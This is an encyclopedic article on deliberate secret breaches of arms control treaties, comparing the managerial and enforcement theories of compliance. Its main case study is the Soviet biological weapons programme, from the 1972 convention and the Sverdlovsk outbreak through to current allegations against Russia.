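# Deliberate clandestine violation of arms control treaties

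## Deliberate cheating and the two theories of treaty compliance

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons, usually because others promise to do the same. Some governments have joined such treaties, or accepted similar duties from the United Nations Security Council, and then deliberately broken them in secret. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after it joined the 1972 ban on such weapons. Iraq hid parts of its weapons programmes from UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, North Korea left plutonium out of its declarations to nuclear inspectors, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the ban on them in 2013. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s over how much such cases matter and how other states should respond. The debate is relevant to any agreement whose parties could gain by cheating, including proposed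 limits on advanced artificial intelligence.

A clandestine violation is a treaty breach that a government commits knowingly and hides from the other parties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe an early example in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Between the world wars, Japan repeatedly and often covertly broke the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships. Its cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced.

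Unlike deliberate cheating, an honest breach is unintentional. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires its members to report their consumption of those chemicals every year. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that four years after the signing only about half had fully done so, and that most of the others were developing countries that could not compile the figures without technical help. Open defiance is intentional but not concealed. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told the British ambassador that the treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality was a scrap of paper. Lawful withdrawal is not a breach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles, let either side leave if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The United States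 gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later.

### How states check one another

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations. It usually starts with a declaration, a state's official account of its relevant materials, weapons, sites or activities. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. The agency's safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections, check that the material stays in peaceful use. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit declared sites on an agreed schedule and compare what they find with the state's records. They count items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras left from the last visit. This works well against a state that diverts material from a declared plant,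 but much less well against one that builds a second plant without declaring it.

For undeclared sites, governments rely largely on national technical means, which are their own remote monitoring methods, such as satellites and signals interception. American and Soviet negotiators built their first strategic arms agreements around these methods, and each side promised not to obstruct the other's monitoring through deliberate concealment. The promise was hard to apply. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while crews worked on them, and said they were protection from the weather. Chayes and Chayes treat the episode as the kind of probing both superpowers expected. A later agreement, SALT II, forbade shelters that impeded monitoring. Satellites can also show a building and its traffic but seldom what goes on inside, and many of the relevant technologies have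 both civilian and military uses.

A challenge or special inspection takes inspectors to a suspect site outside the routine schedule because somebody doubts that the state is complying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. No party asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no compulsory declarations or inspectors, so a party with suspicions can consult the others or complain to the Security Council.

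The Security Council also receives reports from the IAEA's governing board about states that have broken their safeguards agreements. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision to protect itself or a friendly state. Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, considers letting the parties to a disarmament treaty create a body that could authorise force by a supermajority vote, with no veto. The UN Charter is a serious obstacle to this idea because UN members' obligations under it prevail over their obligations under any other treaty.

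No combination of these methods detects every violation. In the late 1970s American officials settled for "adequate verification," meaning that the United States should be able to detect significant evasion in time to respond effectively. That standard depends on the response window, the time between detecting a violation and the point when a response would be too late, and it assumes that somebody will respond.

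### The managerial theory

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, thought that governments and scholars put too much emphasis on punishment. Their view, now known as the managerial theory, is that most breaches come from unclear rules, lack of capacity or delay, and that the best remedies are consultation, help and transparency.

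Chayes and Chayes began by conceding that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. They asked, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's steady respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. In their view, the claim that states usually keep their word and the claim that they keep it only when it serves their interests are both starting assumptions, and a scholar should choose the one that helps with the task at hand. Their task was improving compliance, so they assumed that states generally tend to comply, and gave three reasons for finding this plausible.

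Chayes and Chayes give three reasons why states usually comply with treaties. The first is efficiency, since governments can't reassess every commitment every week. Ministries therefore follow the established rule, and an official who proposes breaking it has a lot of persuading to do. The second is interest. States join treaties by consent, after long domestic and international bargaining that fits the text to their interests and sometimes changes how they see those interests. If breaches are endemic, the bargain was probably a bad one. The third is that officials regard treaties as law and feel bound by them. As an example, Chayes and Chayes compare a Soviet missile defence built when no treaty forbade it with the same defence built in breach of the ABM Treaty. The United States would have answered the first with a suitable countermove and the second with hostility across the board. The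 example is a good one, but a sceptic could use it too, because a state that complies for fear of a hostile reaction is still weighing consequences.

If states tend to comply, their breaches need explaining, and here Chayes and Chayes offer three sources other than bad faith.

- **Ambiguity.** Treaty language leaves room for honest disagreement. When the Reagan administration was developing defences in space, a Pentagon legal unit checked each test against detailed rules meant to keep it within the ABM Treaty. The rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same arrangement from Moscow.
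- **Capacity.** Some governments cannot do what they promised. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states inherited duties to destroy nuclear weapons, and many of them may have lacked the knowledge or money to carry them out.
- **Time.** Large changes take years, so a snapshot can make a state that is on its way to compliance look like a violator. The START agreement on strategic nuclear weapons spread its cuts over seven years.

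These excuses apply less well to arms control than to environmental or labour treaties, from which Chayes and Chayes draw much of their material. They acknowledge that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere. Incapacity and delay can explain why a government has not yet destroyed a stockpile or filed a report, but hardly why it has built a forbidden factory. When a treaty flatly bans something only governments do, ambiguity is the main innocent explanation left for a violation.

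Chayes and Chayes propose remedies that match the causes they identify. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity, and money and technical help deal with incapacity. Transparency, which lets the parties see one another's performance, draws national policy towards the agreed standard over time. They call the method "jawboning". The other parties ask a suspect government to explain itself, then test its explanations in successive forums. Good excuses survive this scrutiny, but a government whose excuses fail eventually has to choose between conforming and openly flouting its obligation, which they think is an uncomfortable position even for a powerful state. Their main arms control example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow eventually admitted was a breach.

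Chayes and Chayes's case against sanctions is mostly practical. In *The New Sovereignty*, the 1995 book that grew out of the article, they argue that coercion is rarely used to enforce treaties, and that sanctions cost too much and are too hard to organise to be relied on. They also question the fairness and legitimacy of sanctions, which tend to work against weak states and which only major powers can impose alone. Retaliation can also set off more retaliation and destroy a treaty that would have survived a minor breach. The book concludes that coercive enforcement "is as misguided as it is costly", a line Perez (1996) quotes in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, an admiring but critical review.

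Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes decide to violate treaties, especially when circumstances have changed since the signing, and that some have joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of honouring them. They play down sanctions "except in egregious cases", and they expect jawboning to separate those few cases from the rest. To support their claim that wilful breach is rare, they appeal to general familiarity with foreign affairs and to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who went through two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases where the government seriously wondered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. The survey covers one country with relatively open archives, so it is weak support for a claim about all states, including closed dictatorships.

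Besides persuasion, Chayes and Chayes rely on exposure to deter cheating. A government that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from cheating, whether or not sanctions follow. Perez finds them "remarkably sanguine" on this point. Some of their own security examples also involve more than exposure. In the 1970s, under American pressure, South Korea and Taiwan dropped plans for plants that could have supplied plutonium. Chayes and Chayes reasonably cite this as evidence that parties demand stricter compliance where the stakes are highest, but it also means that coercion was used in the field where deliberate cheating is most dangerous.

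### The reply: easy treaties are easy to keep

Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance is generally good and formal punishment is rare, but they disputed the inference that punishment is therefore unimportant. They illustrated their objection with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the fact that orchestras that rehearse less pick easier pieces.

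States tend to pick treaties they can easily comply with. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, several famous arms agreements look shallow. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence of how states would behave under more demanding ones.

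The enforcement theory holds that when states can gain by cheating, only a credible threat of penalties keeps them compliant. It rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two parties both do better if they cooperate than if neither does, yet each does better still by cheating while the other cooperates. The invented numbers below show what state A gets in each situation under a shallow limit and a deep one, where zero is the outcome without a treaty. A shallow limit might cap missiles near the levels both sides already have, while a deep one might abolish them.

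| Outcome | Shallow limit | Deep limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both comply | 2 | 6 |
| A cheats, B complies | 3 | 16 |
| A complies, B cheats | −1 | −10 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| What A gains by cheating on a compliant B | 1 | 10 |

The deep treaty is worth three times as much to A as the shallow one, but A gains ten times as much by cheating on it. Twenty hidden missiles change very little if each side keeps a thousand, but they give the cheater a monopoly if both sides were supposed to have given theirs up. Suppose B answers cheating by abandoning the treaty for one round. Under the shallow treaty, A gains 1 by cheating and then loses 2, so B's response deters it. Under the deep treaty, A gains 10 and then loses 6, so the same response no longer deters it. A cheater who stays hidden can also gain for several rounds before B responds.

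Downs and colleagues modeled this for tariffs. In their model, two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100 percent can sustain a cut of 5 percent if a cheater faces two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and beyond about 37 percent even permanent punishment is not enough. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. Their main point is that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need threats of heavier punishment. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement provisions across a set of environmental agreements. That fits the theory, but it does not prove that the provisions made states comply, and none of those treaties dealt with weapons.

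Downs and colleagues used the Washington Naval Treaty as their arms control case because it was ambitious for its time and suffered badly from violations. The treaty was vague in places. It never defined a "naval base" or a "fortification", for example, which matters when judging what Japan built on its Pacific islands. But this vagueness does not explain the oversized cruisers, and technical assistance would not have fixed them. More transparency could have helped, since the United States missed most of the Japanese violations. Yet American officials knew of or suspected some of them, and domestic politics kept them from responding. Downs and colleagues therefore borrow a question from the strategist Fred Iklé, who asked in 1961 what follows detection. The question matters because discovery affects a cheater's decision mainly through the reaction it provokes.

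Downs and colleagues' argument is weakest on the deep arms treaties that succeeded. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons, and START cut warheads by 40 percent, though neither had a mechanism for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons no longer existed. This is plausible for START, but the 1987 treaty came four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The theory also becomes hard to test if every deep treaty that holds can be called shallow in hindsight. They do concede that many agreements, such as rules for emergencies at sea, give nobody a reason to cheat and need no enforcement. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and punishment combined.

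### What cases of cheating can settle

A collection of deliberate violations cannot show how common such violations are. There is no full list of treaty obligations to compare them with, and the known cases are only those that inspectors, defectors, foreign intelligence or a later government revealed. The collection also omits governments that considered cheating but decided against it for fear of the consequences. This is a particular problem for the enforcement theory, because the cases that would best support it are hidden. Chayes and Chayes claim that most breaches are innocent, but they allow for exceptions, so even many deliberate violations would not refute them. Such violations could show that the exceptions do enough harm to need a separate policy.

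Downs and colleagues nevertheless make a case for studying violations. States rarely break treaties when they gain nothing by it, so a sample of breaches contains a high share of treaties that states had a real incentive to break. Such a sample can therefore show how a demanding treaty might fail, but its lessons do not apply to treaties in general.

Researchers can use individual cases to answer narrower questions, such as whether the rule was clear and whether the government had the means and time to obey it. If both were true and the government lied about what it was doing, then ambiguity, incapacity and delay do not explain the violation. Concealment helps to establish intent but is not enough by itself, because armed forces also keep lawful activities secret. Researchers can also check whether the government changed course after consultations, exposure, sanctions or a threat of force.

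Persuasion and coercion have usually been applied together, so both theories can claim the result. In 1993 Chayes and Chayes counted Iraq's repeated retreats before UN inspectors as a possible success for persuasion, but Iraq had also just lost a war and was under a UN embargo. The two camps disagree about oil tankers in the same way. For decades captains ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea. Then a 1978 agreement required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that port officials could easily check, backed by a shift in domestic politics. Downs and colleagues point out that officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

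Part of this dispute is about definitions. Downs counts as punishment any threatened action that would cancel the gain from cheating, including withholding a loan or stalling negotiations on another subject. If that definition also included the embarrassment of being found out, jawboning would count as enforcement too, and the cases could not be used to distinguish the two theories. Comparing them is informative only if clarification, assistance and inspection count as managerial remedies, and penalties that other states impose or credibly threaten count as enforcement, whatever diplomats called them.

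## The Soviet biological weapons programme under the 1972 ban

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had, and from 1975 it ran that programme in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. Soviet leaders knew what they had promised, funded a large organisation to do the opposite, and denied it for as long as the Soviet Union existed, so unclear rules, poverty and delay do not explain the breach. Such deliberate deception makes the case a hard test of consultation and inspection, both of which Western governments tried.

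### What the treaty forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Article I bans the parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs or toxins (poisons that living things produce) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents in war. Article II requires the parties to destroy whatever they already have or turn it to peaceful use.

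The 1972 convention allows work with germs and toxins only for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and an outsider who sees only the bacteria cannot tell which purpose they serve. To judge compliance, other states need to know about quantities, equipment, staff and plans, but the convention gives them no right to this information.

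Britain's original proposal was somewhat stricter than the treaty signed in 1972. Until the late 1960s negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Britain suggested a separate biological treaty in August 1968, and President Nixon helped its prospects in November 1969 by unilaterally ending the American offensive programme. The Soviet Union resisted a separate treaty until 1971, then agreed to one and worked out the final wording with the United States. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the two governments deleted a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. The British draft had relied on investigations after a complaint, chiefly about the use of biological weapons, so even the full text would not have required regular inspections of Soviet laboratories.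 The lack of a ban on research also mattered because the early stages of weapons work can look much like medical science.

The United States accepted a treaty it could not verify partly because it thought it was giving up little. American military officials doubted biological weapons would be much use in battle or as a deterrent, according to *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), a legal study of the convention. Nixon reportedly told his staff that if anybody used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

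When one party suspects a breach, Article V obliges the parties to consult and cooperate to solve the problem, either directly or through international procedures such as a meeting of all the parties. This is close to what the managerial theory recommends, but Article V sets no deadline and does not oblige anybody to admit inspectors to a building. Under Article VI, a party can take its evidence to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Soviet Union could veto such an investigation. No party used Article VI until 2022, when Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour.

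### The decision of 1971

Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, at first with pathogens found in nature. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the programme at the very end of 1971. The UN General Assembly had endorsed the convention by 110 votes to none on 16 December of that year. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971. He says that Soviet documents from the period remain classified, and that the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny it or its offensive purpose. Historians rely mostly on scientists from its civilian side, who were too junior to see how the leadership reached its decisions, so any account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork.

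Leitenberg names the programme's main backers as a small circle of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, the General Staff's 15th Directorate, and senior officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production. Genetic engineering was just emerging abroad, but Soviet biology was far behind the West, in large part because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had suppressed genetics for years. Zilinskas argues that Soviet bioscientists decided to "play the military card", promising new weapons in order to bring the new techniques into the country. The best known of them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who rose high in both the Academy and the Party. If this account is right, the pressure to violate the treaty came partly from scientists who wanted better laboratories and found that the army would pay for them.

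Soviet leaders may also have thought that the Americans were cheating, and American agencies had given them reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation had stopped by mid-year.

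Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision. He added that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. Those papers are too late to show what Brezhnev's circle believed in 1971, so the deception's effect on the original decision remains uncertain. The answer is clearer for the following two decades, when the Soviet programme continued even though Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been.

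Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish for certain what the programme was for, and the reasons for signing the treaty are no better documented, but the incentives to sign are fairly plain. Signing carried little risk for the Soviet Union, since nobody would inspect its laboratories and it could block an investigation in the Security Council. Refusing to sign would have drawn attention to those laboratories. A secret arsenal would also be more useful if other countries gave theirs up. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done. By that measure, the convention was shallow for the United States, which had already renounced its biological weapons, and deep for the Soviet Union, which wanted to build more.

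### Biopreparat

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s. Its institutes and factories did real civilian work, including vaccines and other medicines. This gave its scientists an ordinary professional identity and the state an innocent explanation for new laboratories and foreign equipment.

How much people inside the organisation knew depended on their clearance. Work on weapons against people was codenamed Ferment, and work on weapons against animals and crops was codenamed Ekology. Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, including the military's plans for using the weapons, though some picked up fragments informally from military colleagues. These divisions protected the secret, and they still limit what defectors and former employees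 can tell historians, because a scientist could describe his own institute accurately and be wrong about the programme as a whole.

Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The others belonged to the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the four parts, as well as a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants existed to begin production in a crisis, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. These plants make verification especially difficult because inspectors could visit one in peacetime and find no weapons.

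Estimates of the workforce range from about 30,000 to about 65,000. They differ mainly because the larger totals include the military institutes and the laboratories of other ministries as well as Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, gave figures of more than 30,000 for Biopreparat and about 60,000 for the whole programme. Besides weapons scientists, all these figures include technicians, guards, administrators and people who made ordinary medicines, many of whom knew little or nothing about weapons. Russia has not published personnel records that would allow a proper count, so the totals are only approximate.

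Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), did more than any other book to make the programme famous, but historians do not accept all of it. Alibek described plans to put biological agents on long-range missiles aimed at American cities. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for such missiles. The delivery systems he found could not reach the continental United States, except for Alaska, and he infers that the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

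### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military microbiology facility, Compound 19, stood in the south of the city. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which they said people had bought from private sellers. The KGB took away hospital records. After reports reached émigré newspapers in the West, the US government asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. Moscow replied that the outbreak was natural.

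The United States thought otherwise but had little evidence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by FAS, judged intelligence on Soviet biological work in the 1970s to be "meager and often of dubious value". The meat story was also plausible, because anthrax occurred among livestock in the region. In 1988 Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak presented a detailed account in the United States. They described 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin cases, 96 in total, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, was among the Western scientists who found the explanation credible.

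Meselson had been asking for years to investigate on site, and he got permission after the Soviet Union broke up. He and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* in *Science* in 1994. Without the hospital records, they relied on an official list of the dead, names and dates on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and victims' families. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

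They then worked out where the victims had been during working hours in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would have spread through shops and households, and it is very hard to see why the resulting cases would have lined up with the wind.

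The medical evidence also suggested airborne infection. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept their autopsy notes and tissue samples from the KGB. In 42 cases they found chest damage indicating that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The Soviet physicians had reported no inhalation cases. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that an airborne release from the military facility had caused the outbreak.

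Their study refuted the meat story, but it could not prove a treaty violation by itself, because the convention allows a military laboratory to keep anthrax bacteria for defensive work, and an accident there would not be a breach. The map of deaths showed where the bacteria came from, but not why the facility had them. Establishing that depended on insiders and on what the Russian government would admit. By 1990, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Soviet officials had begun to offer only a few more details about the outbreak. The meat story had by then lasted more than ten years, although hundreds of relatives, doctors and officials in one city knew facts that contradicted it.

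### Pasechnik and the private protests

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He was the first senior witness Western governments had, and he told British and later American officials about a programme much larger and more advanced than most of their analysts had believed possible.

In the spring of 1990 the American and British governments jointly protested in private and asked the Soviet government to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher, their foreign ministers, ambassadors and other senior officials raised it on as many as fifteen occasions with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg is certain, based on Politburo documents, that Gorbachev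 knew about it. Soviet leaders had been discussing it since November 1986 under the label "Special Problems", and had considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. The destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

Gorbachev's ability to close the programme is less certain. Military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo, so he may not have known its full extent. He was also dealing with German reunification, food shortages, independence movements and Boris Yeltsin's challenge to his power, and he had begun to rely on hardliners who would have opposed closure. Leitenberg considers this the weakest period of Gorbachev's rule. If Gorbachev could not close the programme, threats and persuasion would both have worked poorly.

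The protests won some access, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts used up time with long speeches and meals and restricted what the visitors could see. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors still found a reinforced chamber that looked suited to testing explosive devices. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a scientist told them that the institute was working with the smallpox virus, which only two laboratories in the world had international approval to keep. The institute's managers then retracted the statement. The visitors went home convinced that the programme was offensive, but the Soviet government continued to deny it.

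In December 1991 a Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites. Alibek, who had helped to receive the Western experts in January, travelled with it. He later wrote that he had sincerely believed in a secret American programme until he saw abandoned and converted buildings where he had expected to find it. He left Biopreparat soon after the trip. By his account, however, his superiors still wanted the delegation to report that the Americans had a weapons programme. The visit changed his mind, but reciprocal inspection could do little to persuade officials who needed the accusation to justify their own work.

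### Why London and Washington kept quiet

The American and British governments now had a witness and the impressions of their own experts, but they said very little in public. They wanted to protect Pasechnik and the intelligence he had brought. They also wanted to protect Gorbachev, because they needed his cooperation on German reunification and on cuts in conventional and nuclear forces. A scandal could have helped his opponents in Moscow and turned US senators against new treaties with a government that was breaking an old one. It also seemed easier for Gorbachev to close the programme quietly than to confess to it.

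Washington openly accused Moscow of breaching the ABM Treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar. New Paradigms Forum quotes the US warning that it would be "impossible to conclude any future agreements" on strategic arms until the Soviet side corrected the violation. Washington attached no such condition to the biological programme, and Bush and Gorbachev signed the START treaty in July 1991 while Biopreparat was still at work.

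The quiet approach failed in its main aim, because no Soviet government closed the programme. It did bring Western experts into four sites, which a public quarrel might have prevented, and it probably helped keep the other negotiations on course. The destruction of stockpiles began around the time of Pasechnik's defection, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because the Politburo had been discussing that step for three years. Nobody can say whether open accusations would have ended the programme sooner or merely helped the hardliners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991.

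Secrecy also harmed the convention. When its parties met in September 1991 to review it, most of them did not know what Britain and the United States knew. That ruled out the jawboning that Chayes and Chayes recommend, and Gorbachev had to repeat his denials only to a few leaders who had strong reasons not to expose him. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against private persuasion than against public scrutiny, which the two governments did not try.

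### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral process

Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the work had continued until March of that year. He also acknowledged that military work had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. He ordered an end to the programme and promised Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, that he would dismiss the officers in charge. Leitenberg writes that the officers kept their posts and that the order did not abolish the programme. In his view, Yeltsin seems to have thought a decree would be enough.

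More people from the programme then defected, and by September 1992 Britain and the United States had concluded that the work was continuing. That month they pressed Russia into signing a Trilateral Statement, which provided for visits to any non-military biological site at any time, followed by visits to military sites on a reciprocal basis. For a while this allowed the three governments to look inside suspect buildings, which the convention gave them no way to do.

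American and British teams visited civilian sites in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain. One of the American sites was an Indiana plant that the US Army had built for biological weapons during the Second World War and that the drug company Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. Its history gave the Russians material for accusations of their own. When the talks turned to military laboratories, the requirement for reciprocity let Russian negotiators dispute many points, including which sites counted and who should open theirs first. Leitenberg says they obstructed the talks from 1993 until they collapsed in 1996. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but Yeltsin had lost interest. The three main Defence Ministry laboratories never opened to the foreign teams.

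Assistance achieved more than the negotiations did. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian research and commercial work, which gave the donors enough access to satisfy themselves that the work there was now legitimate. Leitenberg adds that virtually no weapons, materials or expertise appear to have spread from the Soviet programme to other countries. This is good evidence for the managerial remedy where, as here, many institutes had lost their state funding and needed foreign partners, and the government was willing to give them up. The army protected the military laboratories, and offers of money did not get the donors into them.

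From 1994 the convention's members also tried to strengthen the treaty itself by negotiating a protocol with binding declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the effort collapsed. They put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Russia has been one obstacle. In December 2025 its procedural objections reduced the annual meeting of the parties to formalities (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). At the same meeting American officials promoted President Trump's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the convention, though many aspects of it were still unresolved.

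By August 2026 the working group had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's final session opens on 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group agrees on the report, the convention will still have no inspectors for some time, because the section on verification mostly lists topics that later discussions might cover.

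### Current allegations against Russia

A death in Siberia in autumn 2026 showed how little outsiders can still learn about Russian laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Daria Shipilova, a young employee of the Anti-Plague Research Institute in Irkutsk, died of what the authorities called severe pneumonia of unknown origin. They denied that she had plague or that there had been an accident at the institute. More than three weeks later, they had still not disclosed the cause of the pneumonia or explained why they had reportedly placed about 200 of her contacts under quarantine or observation (Young, 2026, *Russia's plague lab mystery*). The United States warned Moscow that its silence ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026).

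The anti-plague institutes have done important work against epidemics, but they also supported the Soviet weapons programme, as a biodefence expert points out in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026). That history makes official silence about a laboratory worker's death harder to accept, although the death is not evidence of a weapons programme. The World Health Organization could ask Russia about the death, but the BWC gave no one the power to send an inspector to Irkutsk.

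In its April 2025 report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, the U.S. Department of State assesses that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the convention. It believes that Russia took over the Soviet programme, continued and developed it, and can now produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes. The United States held no talks with Russia about the matter in 2024, but that May it imposed sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons work.

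The published evidence is weaker than the conclusion. American officials point to costly renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once developed viruses as weapons. They also cite Russia's incomplete declarations, its closed military sites, and a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. This is evidence of secrecy and of a capacity that could support a weapons programme, but not of what scientists are doing inside the buildings. The department may have better evidence in the report's classified annexes. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought that Russia might have kept parts of the offensive programme, but that the situation might also be better than people feared, because nobody outside knew what had happened in the three military laboratories since 1992.

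Russia rejects the accusation and has largely withdrawn Yeltsin's admission. Zilinskas writes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reported that Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, called the State Department's 2021 compliance report "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence.

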